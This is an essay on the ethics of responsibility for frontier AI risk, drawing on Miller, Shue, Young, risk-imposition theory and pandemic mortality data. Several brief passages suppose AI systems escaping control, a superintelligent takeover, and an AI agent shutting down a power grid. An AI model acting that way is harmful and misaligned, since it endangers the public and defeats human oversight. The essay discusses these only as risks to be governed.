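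A frontier developer has most of these connections to AI risk. It causes the risk, answers for the results of what it does, can reduce the danger and profits from the business. It can also be blamed if it knowingly neglects precautions. Miller would probably still put its home state first. In his lecture, an international agreement divides the cost of preventing climate change among states, and each state then decides how to divide its share among its citizens and industries. Applied to AI, this would make the United States answerable to other countries for what OpenAI does, but let it choose between a licence, a tax and a limit on computing power. Miller assigns the duty to states partly because nobody could enforce a separate target for every person on Earth. That reason is weaker for AI, because a regulator could deal directly with a dozen companies.

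A state that only buys AI services benefits from them, and it can help with the costs if it is rich. Its strongest connection is community, which gives it duties mainly to its own citizens, such as preparing its hospitals for a cyberattack. In his climate lecture, Miller argues for equal sacrifice: every country able to lift its people out of poverty gives up the same amount of economic growth per person, and the rest are exempt. This argument gives less support for asking more of a state that only buys AI services, because it rests partly on the fact that early emitters acted in ignorance and did limited harm by themselves. Frontier developers know about the danger, so Miller would have more reason to ask their home states for more than an equal share.

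In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, the philosopher Thom Brooks objects that Miller's theory may let states escape the duty to remedy suffering that they caused and are to blame for. He adds that no international mechanism holds such states to account. This could happen with AI if, say, a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, its home state refused to pay and wealthy neighbours had to look after the victims. Miller's defence is that somebody has to help, and Brooks quotes him as calling it "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue. That is a good reason for the neighbours to help, but the home state would still owe them.

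### Shue's unequal burdens

Shue's version of the contribution principle is stricter than the usual "polluter pays" principle, which he regards as entirely forward-looking because it only requires polluters to include the future costs of pollution in their prices. His version also covers past conduct. If a party has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others can demand that it take on extra burdens at least as large as that advantage.

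Shue combines this with ability to pay and a guaranteed minimum. He thinks it is unfair not to guarantee everyone the essentials of a decent life when some people have far more than enough and others lack those essentials. He also thinks it is unfair to ask the poorest to make sacrifices for a problem that mainly worries the rich. He compares this to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and mend the leak in your roof, without promising him a meal. The poorest may still have to cooperate, but others should cover the cost.

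In Shue's view, a frontier developer that exposes people to danger without their agreement should pay more than its rivals' customers or the public, and it can usually afford to. A poor state that only buys AI services owes no money. If the United States wants such a state to report incidents or keep smuggled chips out of its ports, the United States should pay for the inspectors. The poor state may also reasonably ask for help with clean water. A rich buyer should contribute according to its means once it joins a common effort.

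Shue found that under all his principles, rich industrial states should be the first to pay the costs of climate change, because they had become rich partly by polluting. Applied to AI, the principles are less likely to single out the same countries. Germany became rich without building frontier models, so it ranks high on ability to pay and low on contribution. China contributes far more to frontier AI than Germany does but has a much lower income per person. Negotiators therefore have to decide how much weight to give each principle, a choice that Shue could mostly avoid.

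His argument also needs a slight extension to cover AI. The carbon dioxide had already done damage, whereas a developer whose system never fails has imposed only a risk of harm. Counting that risk as a burden on others requires a separate argument that risk can wrong people before any harm occurs.

### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) begins with the clothing industry. At the time, the American retailer J.C. Penney had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. Workers who sewed clothes for such companies often received under 6% of the retail price, and many worked 10 to 16 hours a day in peak seasons. Factory owners asked to raise wages would say that competitors would undercut them. Exporters blamed the big brands, and shoppers thought the problem had nothing to do with them.

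Young, a political theorist at the University of Chicago, calls the usual way of assigning responsibility for harm the liability model. Under this model, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. She still applies it to managers who break labour law or hire thugs to beat workers. But she thinks it is inadequate for structural injustice, in which many people pursue ordinary goals under accepted rules and together expose others to domination or deprivation.

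Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a process has some responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns the future and does not imply guilt, and people can meet it only by working with others. Those with more power over the process have more responsibility. Garment workers also share it, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the factories best, although they may need outside support to organise.

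A frontier developer is more like the famous brand in Young's sweatshop example than the subcontractor who can barely pay his bills. Young would not accept market pressure as a full excuse. She would expect the developer to help change the market, for example by pressing for safety rules that bind itself and its competitors. If the developer also hides a failed test, it deserves blame under the liability model.

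Young asks more of a state that only buys AI services than Miller or Shue does, at least if the state is poor. A state that says it is only a customer gives the same answer as the shopper outside the Disney store. Governments can set conditions on what they buy. In April 2003, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to require manufacturers of clothing for city staff to meet several labour standards. A health ministry could refuse any model that independent evaluators had not tested. One small ministry would have little effect on OpenAI, so it should act together with other buyers. A farmer who has never been online would have no duty of this kind, because the duty comes from taking part in the process rather than from being human.

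Young admits that her essay leaves open how much each participant owes. The You On AI Field Guide's *The Social Connection Model of Responsibility* lists four considerations she used to distinguish responsibilities: power, privilege, interest and the ability to organise with others. These are sensible, but they do not set anyone's share or the amount of money they owe. Young means her model to cover every structural injustice, but she explains it through an industry with thousands of firms. Only a few companies build frontier AI. If the model is applied to AI too readily, one of them could use it to play down its responsibility by falsely presenting itself as one of many.

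### Many hands

Many people can contribute to a catastrophe even when only a few companies are involved. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a city's power grid. One team gathered its training data, another ran the safety tests, and a manager brought the release forward by a month. A cloud company hosted the model, and an electricity firm gave it access to the controls. None of them intended a blackout, and each can point to something that another should have done. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which so many actors influence the result that it becomes extremely difficult to trace responsibility to individuals accurately and fairly.

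Porter and colleagues suggest starting with causation and using a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. In the example of the overloaded camel, ten people load a camel whose back would break under any nine people's bags. No one person's bags are necessary for the collapse, since the other nine people's would be enough. But each person's bags are a necessary part of some sufficient set of nine, so under this test all ten people are causes.

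Causing a harm does not settle whether someone is to blame, and it may not settle who owes the victims anything. Robert Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates a special responsibility to its victims. Robert Merrihew Adams (2014), however, thinks in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that people can be responsible for a bad outcome without fault, because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose, and that many people can share ownership of a risk. On his view, a developer that took every sensible precaution might still be responsible for a disaster, and so might those who joined it in taking the risk.

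The problem of many hands is less serious if people agree beforehand who is responsible for what. A company can name the person who has to approve a release and give her the power to refuse. Outsiders can also hold the company responsible as a whole, without finding out which engineer made which mistake. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as capable of moral and legal responsibility, but not AI systems. On their view, AI systems cannot choose to act differently, so a company cannot pass the blame to its own model.

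### "If we stop, others will go on"

A developer that accepts all this can still say that stopping would be pointless. Suppose five laboratories each run a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent, so a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. If *n* laboratories each run a risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

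For five laboratories at 2%, this is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

| What happens | Laboratories | Risk at each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five go on | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| One stops and the others carry on as before | 4 | 2% | 7.8% |
| One stops and the others hurry a little | 4 | 2.2% | 8.5% |
| One stops and the others hurry more | 4 | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| One stops and the others hurry a great deal | 4 | 3% | 11.5% |
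| One stops and the others slow down | 4 | 1.5% | 5.9% |

If one laboratory stops and the others carry on as before, the total risk still falls by about 1.8 percentage points. The defence that others will carry on anyway therefore works only if they also become more dangerous, in this case by about a quarter, which would cancel the gain. A company that uses this defence should have some evidence of how its rivals would react.

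A laboratory that closes frees up rented chips, engineers and customers, and its competitors may cut safety tests in the rush to get them. But the laboratory could instead keep its chips and move its engineers to safety work. Its rivals might also slow down if they had been racing mainly because they feared losing to it.

Some laboratories make a stronger claim, that they are more careful than the others and that their presence makes the others safer. Suppose a careful laboratory runs a 1% risk, and four others run 2% each with it present but would run 2.5% each without it. Its presence then lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 8.7%. If its presence instead makes the others hurry, raising their risk from 2% to 2.5% each, the total rises from 7.8% to 10.5%. The laboratory is equally careful in both cases, so its good intentions are not enough to establish that it lowers the total risk.

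The example also shows that "contribution" can mean either the difference an actor makes to the total risk or the risk it runs itself. If rivals fully replace a laboratory, it makes no difference to the total. But while it operates, it still runs a 2% risk, and if its system causes the catastrophe, it cannot deny having had a part in it. All five laboratories can argue that rivals would replace them. If that excused every one of them, nobody would be responsible for a 9.6% risk that would disappear if they all stopped. Young noticed the same pattern in the clothing industry, where two new sweatshops are likely to open for each one that closes. She concluded that people should change how the industry works, and did not excuse the owners.

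Whether a laboratory deserves blame for continuing depends on its reasons and what it gains, as well as on these percentages. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle cannot excuse himself by saying that somebody else would have taken it. A doctor who works in a brutal prison because her replacement would be crueller has a much better case, since she is there to protect the prisoners. A frontier developer may sincerely see itself as the doctor, but like the thief it also profits, through revenue and shares. One way to test its sincerity is to ask whether it would support a rule that made all five laboratories stop. A developer that says only its rivals prevent it from stopping is hard to believe if it then lobbies against such a rule.

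If a laboratory can stay without being at fault, it can also leave without being at fault. Suppose one laboratory withdraws, and the total risk returns to 9.6% because the other four then chose to cut their tests. Those four are mainly to blame for the extra risk, even though the withdrawal gave them the opportunity. The laboratory that left may still have acted unwisely if it could easily have predicted their response.

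The defence that someone else would do the same thing anyway is weaker further up the supply chain. If ASML stopped selling its most advanced machines, no other company could soon take over its orders. The American government could stop all the frontier developers under its law at once, so none of them could replace another. It could still argue that China would continue, which is a reason to seek an agreement with China.

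### The builders as gatekeepers

One problem with dividing duties by capacity is that many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. If safety becomes these companies' job, they may also control access to protection against a danger they helped create. They could decide which tests count, who can see the results and which banks receive a warning before a dangerous model comes out.

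Williams makes a related criticism in *Ranking Agents of Justice*. He thinks capacity alone is too simple a test of who should act for justice, and he asks in what order companies and others should step in, especially when a state fails to do its part. A developer may have to write its own safety rules while its home state has none, but that does not entitle it to keep writing them once a competent regulator exists.

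A duty to make something safe also need not include the authority to decide that it is safe. The chemical company should replace the valve, and the inspector should decide whether the new one is good enough. Porter and colleagues recommend that a person's role not conflict with their other duties, citing an engineer who must both deliver a product on time and make sure it is safe. A developer that grades its own model just before a launch has the same conflict. Young describes a similar problem in clothing factories, where researchers found that employer-run monitoring often failed, or even harmed workers, when the workers had no meaningful part in it.

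Developers already decide what to train and release, so refusing to give them any duties would not solve the problem either. A better answer is to make them pay for inspection without letting them choose the inspectors. This is difficult because an inspector of frontier models needs access that only the developer can give and skills that few people outside the industry have. Governments could require the access by law and use a levy on developers to train and pay their own experts. Until they do, even an honest inspector will have to rely on the company to explain how its models work.

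## Who would be harmed, and how badly

The people with a duty to prevent a catastrophe may not be the ones who suffer most from it. How badly a person is harmed depends on their contact with the danger, their sensitivity to it and their ability to recover. For the neighbours of the chlorine tank, these are whether the gas reaches their house, how healthy they are, and what savings and medical care they have afterwards.

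*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) expresses much the same idea as a rough equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

"Exposure" is used more narrowly here to mean contact, and "vulnerability" means sensitivity. The paper's example is also a chemical plant. The owner can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from any town or give the workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs in the equation mean that the factors interact, not that the arithmetic is exact, but they show why disadvantages compound. If a virus infects twice as many people in one country as in another of the same size, and kills twice as large a share of those infected, the first country has four times the deaths.

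### A pandemic in two countries

No engineered pandemic has happened, so Covid-19 is the best guide to how the harm from one might differ between countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* estimates excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number that past trends would predict. Peru had 413 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020, the highest rate in the world that year, while New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021 combined.

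New Zealand, an island country, closed its border early, which kept most people from being exposed to COVID-19 until they could get a vaccine. Peru also locked down early, but most of its workers had informal jobs, and a street vendor with no savings had to go out and sell. Sensitivity was also higher in Peru because hospitals ran short of oxygen and intensive-care beds, and patients died of infections they might have survived elsewhere. To support recovery, New Zealand's government paid employers to keep their staff, while Peru's had trouble finding many of the informal workers it wanted to help.

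Wealth explains only part of such differences. Bulgaria, a member of the European Union, had the highest excess death rate of any country over the two years, at 521 per 100,000. Mongolia, which is much poorer, had fewer deaths than expected. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools results for 79 countries, puts excess deaths at 136 per 100,000 in developing countries and 68 in developed ones. Its estimate for Africa is 35, but the confidence interval runs from −42 to 113, which is too wide to show whether deaths there were above or below the expected level.

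The poorest countries do not stand out in the global totals either. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* puts the toll for 2020 and 2021 at 14.8 million, about 2.7 times the Covid deaths countries reported. *COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics* reports 7.87 million excess deaths in lower-middle-income countries and 0.64 million in low-income countries. Far more people live in the lower-middle-income group, which includes India. Low-income countries also have young populations, and Covid mostly killed the old. An engineered virus that was as deadly to children as to the old would remove that protection.

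### How the gap changes as the danger grows

The table compares three imaginary viruses in a poorer and a richer country. Deaths, as a share of the population, are the share of people infected multiplied by the share of infected people who die.

| Virus | Poorer country | Deaths per 100,000 | Richer country | Deaths per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% infected, 1% of them die | 600 | 30% infected, 0.5% of them die | 150 | 4.0 |
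| Severe | 80% infected, 20% of them die | 16,000 | 60% infected, 12% of them die | 7,200 | 2.2 |
| Near extinction | 99% infected, 99% of them die | 98,010 | 97% infected, 98% of them die | 95,060 | 1.03 |

The ratio approaches 1 as the virus gets worse, because no country's death rate can exceed 100%. At extinction it is exactly 1, and the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's remark about climate change, that the rich have no lifeboats, would hold without exception. But in these examples, inequality causes the most deaths when the virus is severe but survivable. The difference in deaths is then 8,800 per 100,000, compared with 450 for the mild virus and 2,950 near extinction.

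### Attacks on infrastructure and economic collapse

Rich countries are probably more exposed to cyberattacks, since more of their daily life runs on computers. Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026) reports about 800 publicly disclosed attacks in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. Almost 200 were in the euro area, a sixfold increase. These figures understate the problem wherever victims don't disclose attacks, and they don't show how many attackers used AI.

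A farmer who sells maize for cash may barely notice a week without online banking, but her country could still take longer to recover if it has few people who can rebuild a bank's systems. *The threat never sleeps* (Aimienoho, 2026) reports that the World Economic Forum's 2026 cybersecurity survey found capability gaps, a shortage of skilled staff and low confidence in preparedness in Sub-Saharan Africa. These findings are evidence about preparedness, but they don't show how much damage an attack would do.

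Access to the best defences is unequal too. *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos* (Das and Panda, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model to selected American enterprises in April 2026. That month India's finance minister warned that her country's banks might not be able to cope with such models. The International Monetary Fund worried that attackers could hit the same weakness in many widely used systems at once. A bank without early access to the model has to wait for somebody else to find and repair such a weakness.

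An economic collapse would destroy more dollars in rich countries because they have more to lose. But a family living on $900 a year may have to eat less if it loses a tenth of its income, and a family on $80,000 probably won't. Rich governments can also usually borrow to support people who lose their jobs, while a poor government may have to cut spending when its citizens need it most.

### What 272 experts judged

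Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who is responsible for addressing them. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

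The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage of similar gravity that is harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy.

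The experts did this for the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest severity scores.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
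| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With precautions, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and none of the 24 fell below 5%. These numbers can't be added together, because one catastrophe could make others more likely and the categories overlap. For example, a bioweapon made with AI could count under both of the top two risks.

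A "catastrophe" in this survey can also be much smaller than the word suggests. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of US yearly output, but more than the yearly output of most countries. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave far lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, for a much larger disaster that would kill about 800 million people.

The experts then rated seven kinds of actor for vulnerability and responsibility, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, organisations that deploy AI, infrastructure providers (such as cloud companies), governance actors (such as governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and "affected stakeholders", who feel the effects of AI without necessarily using it.

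Users and affected stakeholders were rated the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 to 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. Infrastructure providers got 2 for most risks. Responsibility ratings were almost the reverse, with general-purpose developers and governance actors getting 4 to 5 for most risks and affected stakeholders getting 2 to 3. One dissenter compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that manufacturers would end up making blunt knives if they had to answer for knife crime.

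Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a moral hazard, meaning that some people decide how much risk to take while others bear much of the harm. A developer that delays a product to make it safer loses business immediately, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Aviation has a similar mismatch, since passengers depend on manufacturers and regulators to prevent crashes, but it also has compulsory standards, enforcement and liability. Comparable rules for AI are new or missing. Saeri and colleagues add that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could both neglect it.

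Moral hazard is a weaker explanation for why a developer would risk extinction, because extinction would kill its directors and their children as well. The directors might still accept more risk than outsiders would because they expect to gain more from success.

The survey records judgements about future harm, so it doesn't measure how much harm AI has done. Its participants specialise in AI risk but don't have proven records as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the participants who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America. Three came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

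Two definitions also limit what the ratings can show. "Vulnerability" covered exposure and sensitivity but left out the ability to recover, which is where rich and poor countries may differ most. "Responsibility" combined the obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm, so readers can't tell which of these mattered most to an expert who gave a developer a 5.

The survey also compared kinds of actor rather than countries, so a retired teacher in Oslo and a herder in Chad both count as affected stakeholders. It defined vulnerability partly by how much an actor interacts with AI or depends on it, and the experts rated finance and information as more vulnerable than agriculture. Applied to countries, that reasoning could make a poor farming nation look fairly safe, though an engineered virus could spread there even if the country had no computers.

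### The case that developing countries are more exposed

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) discuss AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect it to harm the Global South more than the rest of the world, through poverty, war, repression, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures and mass death. They count more than 130 countries in the Global South, excluding China.

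Their best evidence concerns weaknesses that already exist. Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Local forces could get AI weapons from abroad, since foreign powers already face accusations of supplying drones to the factions in Sudan. Critics have warned about AI surveillance of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and many countries have weak privacy laws or corrupt courts. These facts make it plausible that a government or militia would misuse more capable AI and that nobody in the country could stop it.

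The argument about manipulation is more speculative. One survey found higher trust in AI in Brazil, India, China and South Africa than in rich countries, but people who trust AI more are not necessarily easier to deceive. Abungu and colleagues also point to low literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa, using a figure from a safari company's website, and to research that links education with resistance to false information. We can only guess whether any of this predicts how people will respond to a manipulative AI system.

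On poverty, they rely mostly on economists' projections that automation will make cheap labour less valuable and bring work back to rich countries. They also use Myanmar as an analogy. Internet access there rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and people used the new platforms to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. The case shows that foreign technology can do great damage in an unprepared country, but it isn't evidence of how likely AI is to do the same.

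In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute in New York, Singh and Vale argue that a society's vulnerability and exposure help determine what counts as an existential risk, along with the threat itself. They claim that the Global South already faces military, economic and environmental risks of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those people fear from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Their examples include autonomous weapons in Libya, call-centre workers in the Philippines who may lose their jobs to chatbots, and electronic waste.

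These harms deserve attention, but the essay offers no figures showing that they are on the same scale as extinction. It forecast that bots might do 35% of call-centre work by the end of 2021, but the Philippine industry kept adding workers for years afterwards. Singh and Vale are more persuasive about the word "existential", because a disaster that wiped out one small nation would be final for that nation, even if everyone else recovered.

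Newer work has added few measurements. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) describes the risks to African communities as "potentially more severe", but it cites Abungu and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, says only that countries in the Global South "may" bear a disproportionate share of the risks. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules aimed at frontier models overlook simpler surveillance tools that African, Asian and Latin American states import.

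Some of the uncertainty is about whether advanced AI would help or harm people. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a best case in which it gives everyone access to knowledge and essential services wherever they live, and a worst case in which it makes people who are already marginalized irrelevant to the world economy. A clinic with no doctor could gain more from a good medical model than a hospital full of specialists would, and that gain would improve the ability of the clinic's country to recover from other disasters.

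Nobody can measure how the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened would be distributed. On present evidence, the claim that developing countries are more exposed is best supported when it means they would have more trouble recovering, because money, skilled staff and working institutions help after almost any disaster. It is least supported when it means they are more likely to be hit in the first place, since a cyberattack could be more likely to affect people in New York than people in rural Niger.

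### Does unequal exposure matter if the main danger is extinction?

One could object that differences between countries, such as the quality of their hospitals, won't matter if AI kills everyone. Abungu and colleagues partly support this objection. When they discuss extinction, they no longer argue that the Global South would suffer more. Instead, they argue that extinction would conflict with a concern for future generations found in many of its communities, and that mass death there would be especially unjust if it came from technology that mainly benefits richer countries.

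How much the reply proves depends on the probabilities. Suppose that extinction has a chance *e*, a lesser catastrophe has a chance *c*, and the lesser catastrophe would kill a share *d* of a country's people. If only one of them can happen, a resident's chance of dying is

*e* + *c* × *d*.

Suppose a lesser catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 2% of people in a poor country and 0.5% in a rich one. It then adds 0.2 percentage points to a poor person's risk of death and 0.05 to a rich person's. If the chance of extinction is 3%, their total risks are almost the same, at 3.2% and 3.05%. If it is 0.1%, the totals are 0.3% and 0.15%, so the poor person faces twice the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely can therefore reasonably say that it accounts for most of everyone's risk, but someone who thinks it is very unlikely can't dismiss the inequality this way.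 The calculation also leaves out harm to survivors, who may lose their homes or go hungry, as many would in a famine after a nuclear war.

The reply also fails for existential catastrophes that nearly everyone survives, such as a permanent dictatorship that treats its supporters well and a minority terribly.

Unequal exposure could even make extinction more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken societies until they can no longer withstand a shock. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines indirect routes to disaster from AI systems much weaker than superintelligence. If a country can't detect a new virus quickly, the virus has more time to reach every other country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded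 Law* (2026) argues that AI failures and misuse can similarly spread from states that lack the capacity to oversee AI to states that govern it well.

This gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for laboratories and cybersecurity teams in poor ones. That reason is weak for a decisive catastrophe, since a better hospital in Lima would not stop a system that had escaped control in California. The developer or its home state would have to act before the system escaped. Their precautions could still harm some people more than others, for instance if they kept a useful medical model out of a country with few doctors.

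## Imposed risk, consent and a say in the decision

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has compared the heads of AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. In ordinary Russian roulette the player risks his own life, but in Russell's version he points the gun at someone else. If the chamber is empty, the target is unhurt, but most people would still say that the player had wronged her. Henry Shue's argument about unfair burdens can cover AI only if imposing a risk can wrong someone even when no harm follows, because so far most of what developers have imposed is risk.

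Risk imposition means subjecting others to a chance of harm by one's own choice, whether or not harm follows. The case against frontier developers goes like this:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people without their consent or a fair return.
2. Frontier developers say that their work carries such a risk.
3. The people at risk have not consented, and many of them get no fair return.
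4. So the developers are wronging those people now, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

The second line is about what developers say, and they could be mistaken. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction and repeated the warning to the Security Council. If they are wrong, they have endangered nobody, but they have still been reckless, like someone who pulls the trigger of an empty gun believing it is loaded. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who want to build artificial general intelligence to show that the risks are manageable, not on their opponents to show the reverse. That seems right for people who have warned of the danger themselves, but it doesn't tell us how much proof is enough.

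### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

If a herder in Chad never hears of AI and dies of old age at ninety, it is hard to say what a developer in California took from him by exposing him to AI risk. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where lawyers review scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that a risk reduces a person's autonomy even if she never notices it, much as traps laid across a field leave her fewer safe places to walk. The reviewer finds this inadequate as an account of how risk takes anything away. The trap example does seem to work best for someone who might have wanted to cross the field, and the herder had nowhere to go that was free of AI risk.

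Rights theorists start from the person's claim against others. But if people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, almost everything is forbidden, because a driver might hit a cyclist and a faulty toaster might burn down the flat next door. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, stresses how much of modern life, from cars to chemicals to construction, imposes such risks. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two possible solutions. One counts only risks above some threshold as violations, and the other lets people infringe the right as long as they compensate. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks paralysis is probably fatal to such a right unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to avoid paralysis by weighing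 the rights of the people at risk against those of the people who want to act.

Nobody has established how much risk it is acceptable to impose on people without their consent, but that may not matter much here, because a risk can be clearly too high even when the exact threshold is unknown. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders considers the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists had worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it would not. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence, but he thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high. No frontier developer has published a comparable calculation for AI.

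Paralysis is also less of a worry when few people impose the risk. A billion drivers can't ask permission for every trip, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI's risks to public safety could come largely from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a final large training run or release a model. A rule requiring developers to get approval for a dozen such decisions a year would not stop other people from going about their activities.

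### What Jeb could object to

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and contractualists don't add objections together. They therefore think it would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his death is a far heavier burden than any one person's discomfort.

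Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of an Amish farmer called Jeb to explain how contractualists disagree about risk. Jeb never flies, but he lives under a flight path. Over his lifetime, he has a one in a million chance of being badly injured by a piece falling off an aircraft. Ten million people live in the same situation, so we should expect about ten of them to be injured this way, though nobody knows which ten.

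On the "ex ante" view, Jeb's complaint is assessed before anybody takes off, when he faces only a tiny risk. It weighs less than a traveller's loss if flying stops, so flying is permissible. On the "ex post" view, the complaint that counts is that of whoever will lose an arm. It outweighs any one traveller's convenience, so flying is wrong unless the victims get enough compensation. Most people think flying is permissible, which makes the ex post view look too strict.

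Extinction is a different kind of risk, as the table shows. It uses Saunders's 1 in 1,000 as an example, not as an estimate.

| | Debris from aircraft | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People at risk | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Average number of victims | 10 | 8 million |
| Chance that there is any victim | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |

The ex post view is strict about aircraft because somebody will almost certainly get hurt. With extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, and at these odds probably nobody will. Endörfer allows that even ex post contractualists might discount such an unlikely harm. But the ex ante complaint is now a thousand times larger than Jeb's, and everyone alive has it. So critics of AI companies don't need the stricter ex post view. If the risk is anywhere near what the companies' own leaders fear, people have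 a serious complaint even on the more permissive ex ante view, and only a large benefit to each of them could answer it.

### A fair return

Forecasts of that benefit vary widely. The Straits Times reports that the World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries make a hundred years of progress in ten, provided they soon fix their shortages of electricity, internet access and skills. The International Monetary Fund forecasts about 4% of extra output for Sub-Saharan Africa over ten years, and only under the right circumstances. A family without clean water might reasonably accept some danger for the progress the World Bank describes, but the IMF's forecast gives them much less reason to. Neither forecast shows that the gains depend on training ever more capable models at the present speed, and a clinic could benefit considerably from existing models.

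Endörfer adopts the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe that a slower pace, or at least the option of one, would be safer. If they are right, the public could accept AI but reasonably reject the race to develop it.

Going slower also harms people. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that the safer route takes a year longer. The delay then results in 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of eight billion people. On average, waiting saves lives if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A cut that large is easy to imagine if the risk is 5%, but impossible if the whole risk is 0.01%.

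Contractualists wouldn't do this sum, because it adds up deaths across people. Their method may still favour speed. A patient who will die next year without a new drug has a far stronger personal complaint against delay than a healthy person has against an extra 0.1% risk. But at present nobody can tell a particular patient that AI will cure her by a particular date, so her complaint must also be discounted for that uncertainty.

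### Consent, compensation and representation

People who say that the public "has no say" in AI may be asking for any of three protections. Consent lets each person refuse a risk. Compensation makes up for what she loses. Representation gives her someone who speaks for her when others decide and has to answer to her afterwards. A person can have one without the others. Someone may be generously compensated for an injury he never agreed to risk, and a voter on the losing side has representation but hasn't consented to what the winners do.

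Using an AI company's products doesn't mean consenting to the risks of its future systems, though some defenders of these companies treat it as consent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list hasn't agreed to the risks of a system that the company will build three years later, and may not know about them. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and nobody forced them to sign up, but they can't consent on behalf of people who don't use AI.

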